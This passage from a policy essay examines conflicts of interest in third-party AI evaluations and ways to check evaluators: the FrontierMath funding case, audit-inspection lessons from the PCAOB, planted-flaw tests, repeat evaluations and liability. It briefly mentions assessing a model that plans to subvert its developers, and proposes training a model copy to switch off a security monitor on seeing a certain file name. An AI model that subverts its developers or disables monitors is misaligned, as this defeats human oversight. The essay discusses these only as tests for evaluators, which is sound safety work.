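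The companies could not veto the report and received a draft only a week before publication, as a courtesy. They could still redact or anonymize information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says that its reliance on strong working relationships with companies affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

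METR stands by its conclusions, and most careful evaluators would drop a claim they couldn't defend. But evaluators rarely describe this kind of influence on their own work. It happened even though METR is a nonprofit that takes no money from AI companies, so having a donor or a common fund pay evaluators won't be enough to prevent it. A contract can at least keep participants from withdrawing unnoticed, by having all of them agree at the start that the evaluator may publish who withdrew and at what stage.

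### How OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath stayed hidden

Confidentiality can also hide who is paying. In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI, without mentioning that OpenAI had funded the work. Epoch disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, whereas earlier models had solved less than 2%.

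Epoch said in January 2025 that its contract had barred it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the time of o3's launch. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about that role, and some might have refused to take part if they had. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, with only a verbal agreement not to train its models on them.

None of this proves that OpenAI misused the problems. Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, and it solved about 10% of them. OpenAI had reported its higher score for a different version of the model, and Epoch used an updated set of problems and probably less computing power. Outsiders had no good way to tell how much of the gap came from these differences.

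Epoch acknowledged that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors, and promised to be open with them from the start in future. It also published what OpenAI owned and could see, and arranged to hold back the solutions to about 50 problems. A set that small can reveal only a large advantage from OpenAI's access. A model that could solve 25% of such problems would have less than a 1% chance of solving five or fewer out of 50, so a result that low would be suspicious. A result of nine or fewer would be much weaker evidence, because the same model would score that low about one time in six.

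Anyone paying for a benchmark can avoid most of this trouble by letting the evaluator name its funders before contributors start work, and by agreeing to written limits on how the questions may be used. If the developer needs some of the questions for its own research, the evaluator can keep a larger share secret and report the scores on the two sets separately.

### Rules on conflicts of interest

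Financial auditing has the most developed rules on conflicts of interest. Many of the American rules come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. The act bars auditors from selling several services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial information systems, to the listed companies they audit. The client's audit committee must approve most other services.

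The equivalent rule for AI would stop an evaluator from selling advice or products to the developer it examines. Apollo Research offers a monitoring tool called Watcher, and part of its work at OpenAI is to assess whether anyone would notice a model planning to subvert its developers. A finding that OpenAI's monitoring was weak would help advertise tools like Watcher, but if OpenAI were a customer for the tool, Apollo would have a reason to be lenient. Transluce has a similar product, Docent, for analysing the behaviour of AI agents.

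Goodfire's position is more awkward. It will use its own platform in its work at OpenAI, and OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, but the prospect of such a sale could still matter far more to a company's owners than any evaluation fee. A contract should bar acquisition talks during the evaluation and for a year afterwards. A developer should also describe work done mainly for its own researchers as consulting.

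American rules also forbid audit team members from owning shares in the client. A ban on lead AI evaluators owning shares in the developer they evaluate should cover rival developers too, since someone with shares in OpenAI could profit from a harsh report on Anthropic. Former employees of a private company may hold shares in it that they can't easily sell. They could still advise on technical questions, but someone else should write the conclusions.

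Limits on income from one client are harder to copy. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when a client such as a listed company provides more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years in a row. An AI evaluator that earned all its fees equally from the six companies in the White House Accord would get about 17% from each and exceed the limit with every client. An evaluator with three equal clients could meet a 40% limit, which a payer could lower as the market grows.

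The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also has a cooling-off rule, under which a firm can't continue as auditor if someone from the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or finance chief within a year. If an evaluation contract copied this rule directly, a developer could get rid of a troublesome evaluator by hiring one of its staff. It would be better for the developer to promise not to recruit anyone from the team for a year, so that the evaluator doesn't lose the work. The protocols for the four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

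Listed American companies must publish what they pay their auditors, with separate figures for auditing and other services. An AI evaluator's report could likewise state the fee, the value of any free computing and any other business with the developer. *Audit Cards*, a 2025 paper by Staufer, Yang and colleagues, proposes a standard summary of an evaluation's context, including who the auditor is, what access it had and how others reviewed the work. Most of the reports the researchers examined left out important details such as conflicts of interest.

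A common format also makes contracts easier to compare, which matters because Brundage and colleagues found that most are custom-made and rarely public. Transluce will use AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluators' minimum operating conditions, to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. Disclosure lets readers see which of these protections an evaluator had, though it won't remove a conflict of interest on its own.

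### When strict rules leave too few evaluators

The main objection to such rules is that they would exclude most of the people who can do the work. Many experts on frontier models have worked for a developer, and some evaluators, such as Accenture, do other business with developers.

How many evaluators a rule on past employment excludes depends on how widely it applies. Suppose 30 people are qualified to lead a certain kind of evaluation, and a different five of them have recently worked for each of six developers. A rule against anyone who has recently worked for any developer would exclude all 30, while a rule that bars people only from evaluating their own former employer would leave 25 for each developer.

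This doesn't work for shares, because of the conflict over rivals, or for subjects in which only two or three people in the world are competent. In those cases a payer may have to accept someone with a conflict. It can limit that person's role, have someone without the conflict write the conclusions, and publish the reason for the exception. The exception should cover only one evaluation, so the payer has to look for a better candidate before the next one.

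## Checking the auditor's own work

Contract terms and conflict-of-interest rules deter a bad audit only if someone is likely to discover it. An evaluator on a flat fee can skip tests, and one paid by the finding can exaggerate, as long as nobody examines the work afterwards. In the earlier calculation, raising the chance of discovery from 5% to 50% cut the penalty needed to keep an evaluator honest from $4.8 million to $480,000. A payer can raise that chance by inspecting the evaluator's files, planting flaws for it to find or paying a second team to repeat its tests. Courts can add to the pressure by letting injured people sue. (Figures below without a named source are illustrative.)

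### How the United States inspects financial auditors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act set rules on conflicts of interest and also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Those companies still choose and pay their auditors.

Listed companies and stockbrokers must pay for the Board through a yearly fee, which totals $306 million in 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*. The audited companies pay this fee, not the audit firms that the Board inspects, so an audit firm can't threaten to withhold it.

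The Board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones every three years. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers parts of 64 Deloitte audits. Inspectors picked 48 because of the audits' risks, 12 at random, and four for a team studying particular topics, such as work that Deloitte had sent to offshore centres. In three of the 64, they concluded that Deloitte had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion.

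All three came from the risk-based group, as did every deficient audit at Deloitte the year before. Reviews of the 24 audits chosen at random over those two years therefore found no serious deficiencies, but a firm with deficiencies in 12% of its audits would still have about a 5% chance of that result. An AI inspector would need to choose some cases by risk, to find more faults per review, and others at random, to measure how common faults are. It would also need to review more than a dozen random cases a year before drawing conclusions about any one evaluator.

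The Board's inspectors work mainly from the auditor's files and have no direct access to the client's managers or accounts. They can tell whether the auditor did enough work, but often not whether the accounts were wrong. Similarly, someone who inspected an AI evaluator's transcripts could tell whether the evaluator ran the tests it promised and reported the results, but not what a better test would have found.

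### Two explanations for falling deficiency rates

Ho and Flook (2026) report in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies has fallen quickly at all six of the largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
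| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for the improvement. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the industry's own Center for Audit Quality, also describes the figures as a sign of meaningful progress.

George Kramer, who worked in the Board's legal office for 12 years, is sceptical. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have lowered the combined rate for the first four firms to 14–17% in 2025, but it fell to 8%. He puts the chance that random variation explains EY's improvement at 1 in 6,000.

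Kramer suspects that the Board removed findings its staff had proposed. Firms have 30 days to challenge a draft report, and can then ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the Board, to review the final version before publication. The Board dated all four reports on the same day in 2025 but spread them over nine weeks in 2026, and the last was for EY, where the Board's chair used to work. Kramer admits that his explanation is speculative, and the firms may simply have improved. BDO and Grant Thornton, which have less political influence, improved sharply too. Inspectors still faulted 66% of the brokerage firm audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

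Outsiders can't tell whether a low deficiency rate comes from good audits or lax inspectors, because the law keeps the exchanges over draft reports confidential. An AI inspectorate could make its figures easier to interpret by publishing how many draft findings it withdrew and why.

### The Board's legal and political position

The Board's compulsory fee protects it from the audit firms, but not from the government. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the rule that protected the Board's members from dismissal, as Federal News Network's *What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act ruling means to agencies* (2010) reports. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the Board, but the Senate removed that part. The SEC then replaced all but one of the Board's members.

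The SEC also controls the Board's budget. It approved $362 million for 2026, a cut of about 9%, and reduced the chair's pay by 52%, according to CFO Dive. The Board has asked for $350 million for 2027, which the SEC had not yet approved as of November 2026 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

The Board also faces a legal threat from an accountant who has sued to challenge its funding, the appointment of its members and its disciplinary system. In June 2026 an appeals court decided only that he couldn't use a pseudonym (*Auditor Liability Bulletin*, from the law firm King & Spalding, 2026).

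The Board brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025 and its fines fell by half, to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). That averages $476,000 per action. If an AI evaluator stood to lose $240,000 by reporting a fault and risked only a $476,000 fine by hiding it, reporting would make financial sense only if it expected to be caught more than half the time. Most of the deterrence would have to come from the damage to its reputation.

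### Whether inspection improves audits

Some foreign governments bar the Board from inspecting auditors in their countries, even when those auditors have clients listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors the Board could inspect with auditors it couldn't. Those it could inspect more often reported serious weaknesses in their clients' controls and warned that a client might not survive. Their clients also manipulated earnings less.

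Countries that block inspectors may differ in other ways, and one of the three measures, whether the auditor warned about the client's survival, is doubtful. Aobdia found in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* that audits with such a warning were more likely to have deficiencies, not less. The other two measures don't have that problem.

DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied audits of companies' safeguards against accounting errors, which resemble the checks an AI auditor might make on a developer's safety procedures. When inspectors found more deficiencies in these audits, the auditors went on to issue more adverse opinions. A 2015 version of the paper adds that the clients who received adverse opinions deserved them, so the auditors had not just become harsher with everyone. Audit fees also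 rose.

The result is encouraging because, as Defond and Lennox point out, clients are more likely to dismiss auditors who charge higher fees or issue adverse opinions. Inspection seems to have worked against that pressure without removing it.

Inspections work less well when auditors can predict them. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, a study of the checks that audit firms run on their own staff, reports that teams could often guess which audits the firm would inspect and put more work into those. After a good rating, they returned to their old level of effort. An inspector of AI evaluators should therefore wait until an evaluator has delivered its report before deciding whether to inspect that work, and should sometimes inspect the same evaluator again soon after a good result.

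Inspection is also expensive. The Board reviewed over 880 audits in a year, and registration and inspections took more than half of its staff costs, according to Accounting Today. If half of the $273 million budgeted for staff in 2026 pays for a similar number of reviews, each costs about $155,000. One Board member argued in PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* that inspections could be done with fewer people if they examined firms' quality control systems instead of individual audits. That might save money in AI too, but an evaluator with excellent written procedures can still leave an alarming transcript out of its report.

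The slowness of inspections is a bigger problem. The inspection reports published in August 2026 mostly cover accounts for 2024, so they appeared about 20 months after many of those financial years ended. A developer that releases a model every two months would have released ten more by then. Such late findings could still lead an evaluator to change its habits, but they would come too late to help decide whether to release the model it had evaluated.

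Kalkar and colleagues want an oversight body for AI evaluators to review a mix of randomly chosen evaluations, evaluations with serious consequences and evaluations that attract credible complaints. The body would accept each evaluation, accept it with corrections or declare it materially deficient. If a conclusion lacked support, the evaluator would have to repeat the analysis at its own expense, and an evaluator with serious or repeated failures would get no new assignments. For a model that changes quickly, the evaluator could deposit its transcripts with the oversight body on the day it delivers its report, so that a first review takes days instead of months. Such a review works even for a danger that has never caused harm, as long as the evaluator tested for it.

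### Planting a flaw with a known answer

Inspectors can see whether an evaluator followed its plan, but they don't know how many flaws the plan missed. To measure this, a checker can train a copy of a model to do something dangerous in particular circumstances, such as switching off a security monitor when it sees a certain file name. The checker then gives the copy to several teams without telling them about the flaw and counts how many teams find it.

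Forensic science laboratories already use tests with known answers to measure their staff's performance. Kalkar and colleagues propose similar tests for AI evaluators, mixed into routine work where possible so that the evaluators can't tell which cases are tests.

A test can measure the effect of money only if the audit team doesn't know it is being tested. A team that knows has no client to please, so its score reflects its skill but not its willingness to report bad news. If the team believes it is doing an ordinary job, the checker can compare its transcripts with its report, which separates missed flaws from underreported ones more clearly than most other methods. If a flaw appears in neither, the team missed it, either honestly or through too little effort. If the transcripts show that the team saw the flaw but the report omits it, the team underreported.

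The same design can expose all three failures that money can cause:

- To measure underreporting, the checker plants a flaw that the evaluator's standard tests are almost certain to reveal.
- To measure overreporting, it includes copies with no planted flaw and has a referee count the false or duplicate faults in each report.
- To measure neglect of hard questions, it makes some flaws appear once in 100 uses and others once in 10,000.

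To compare payment rules, a checker could randomly assign teams to client-paid and common-fund contracts and give them all the same time and access. If client-paid teams reported a planted flaw half the time and fund-paid teams 80% of the time, the checker would need about 39 tests of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $60,000 each, the tests would cost about $4.7 million, less than half of the smallest yearly contribution that Koivula and Tlaie suggest for one developer. Small exercises are much less informative. If all four teams in an exercise find a flaw, the true success rate could still be as low as 47%.

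Evaluators would learn the style of the planted flaws, so the checker has to keep inventing new ones and build them into each new generation of models. The checker also needs the developer's help to alter an unreleased model. The few employees who know about the flaw must not have contact with the evaluator, because they might reveal it, and the developer needs strict controls to keep the altered copy from reaching the public.

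Planted flaws are especially useful for new technology because they make it possible to test an evaluator before anyone is harmed. But the test only covers dangers that someone has imagined. A flaw that researchers trained into a model on purpose may also be easier or harder to find than one that arose by accident, so an evaluator that finds 80% of planted flaws may not find 80% of real ones.

### Repeating the evaluation with a second team

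A second team can look for real faults in the model the first team examined, as the backchecks in Gujarat did for pollution. It should start without seeing the first team's results, and its pay should not depend on whether it agrees with them.

When two teams disagree, the payer should first check that they tested the same version of the model with the same settings, and then consider whether chance explains the gap. If one team saw a dangerous behaviour in two of 100 runs and the other in eight of 100, a gap that large would arise about one time in ten even if the underlying rate were the same. With 1,000 runs each, the same percentages would almost certainly reflect a real difference between the tests.

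Next, each team can run the other's tests. If each set of tests gives the same results as it did before, the teams chose different things to measure, and the payer has learned that the model is dangerous in some conditions and not in others. If the teams' results agree but their conclusions don't, they disagree in judgement. Kalkar and colleagues would send such disputes to a panel of evaluators who had no part in the original work, and would record any points that remain unresolved. Recording them is better than forcing a compromise, since a reader may need to know that competent people disagreed.

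A single disagreement with a second team is weak evidence that a client-paid evaluator was lenient, but a pattern of disagreements can be much stronger evidence. If neither side tended to be milder, the evaluator would have less than a 1% chance of reaching the milder conclusion in at least 16 of 20 disagreements. The second teams might be unusually harsh, so the payer should compare several evaluators with the same second teams.

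Agreement between two audit teams is weaker evidence when they use the same methods. If each team has a 30% chance of missing a fault, both will miss it 9% of the time if their errors are independent, but shared methods could raise that to nearly 30%. A payer can reduce this risk by choosing a second team with a different approach, though this may make the results harder to compare.

Repeating one evaluation in five adds about 20% to the testing bill, or an average of $12,000 for each $60,000 evaluation. The second team also needs the model in its original form. Updating or deleting the model can make a repeat impossible even if the developer never refuses anyone access, so the contract should require the developer to keep an unchanged copy for perhaps a year. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. Repeating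 the evaluation on the old copy can still check the evaluator's work, but assessing whether the current model is safe requires a new test.

### Letting injured people sue the auditor

Liability leaves the checking to people harmed by the product, who have the strongest reason to look for mistakes. The litigation over French breast implants shows how uncertain this check can be. In the European Union, breast implant manufacturers choose and pay a private body to certify their products. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, which secretly filled implants with industrial silicone, and patients sued the certifier.

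In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine the devices or search the manufacturer's business records, but had to act if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left the conditions for compensating patients to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected one patient's claim later that year. A French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, more than a decade after the implants left the market.

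A duty that starts only when evidence appears gives a certifier some reason not to look for any. An AI contract or law can avoid this by listing checks that the evaluator must always do, such as comparing the developer's summary with a random sample of its original records. A court could then decide whether the evaluator did those checks, which is easier than deciding whether it should have been suspicious.

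Lawsuits cost the payer little at first, but evaluators will raise their fees to cover insurance. An evaluator with a 1% chance each year of losing a $20 million case must add at least $200,000 a year to its fees. Insurance pays victims whom a small evaluator couldn't compensate, but it also gives the evaluator less reason to be careful, unless the insurer inspects its work and charges careless evaluators more. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. This would keep careful firms in the market, but it requires a clear definition of good practice.

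Liability is the least suited of the four methods to new dangers. A claimant usually needs an injury, a way to link it to the model and proof that a competent evaluator would have noticed the fault, and nobody can sue over a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Frequent updates also give evaluators a defence. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to the version and uses that the evaluator examined. This is sensible, but someone harmed by a later version may then have no claim.

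### Who should pay the checker

A body that checks evaluators shouldn't depend on them, because it would then have the same reason to be lenient with them that they have to be lenient with developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. Its standards would need final government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for published assessments of audit quality. Insurers and investors are particularly suitable funders because they can lose money by relying on a bad report.

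As with a common fund, any contribution from developers should be compulsory. But the Board's recent history shows that whoever approves the budget can still weaken the inspections. A law could protect the budget and also set a minimum number of random inspections that no official can reduce. The checker should receive the same pay whether or not it faults the evaluator, and its own inspectors should occasionally be tested with a file that contains a planted error.

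A common fund could pay for checks from its own budget. If it spent $10 million a year on AI evaluations and added $2 million for checking, it could buy 20 repeat evaluations and 13 planted-flaw tests, assuming each check of either kind cost $60,000. Someone outside the fund's management should choose the cases, because a bad result would also embarrass the managers who hired the evaluator.
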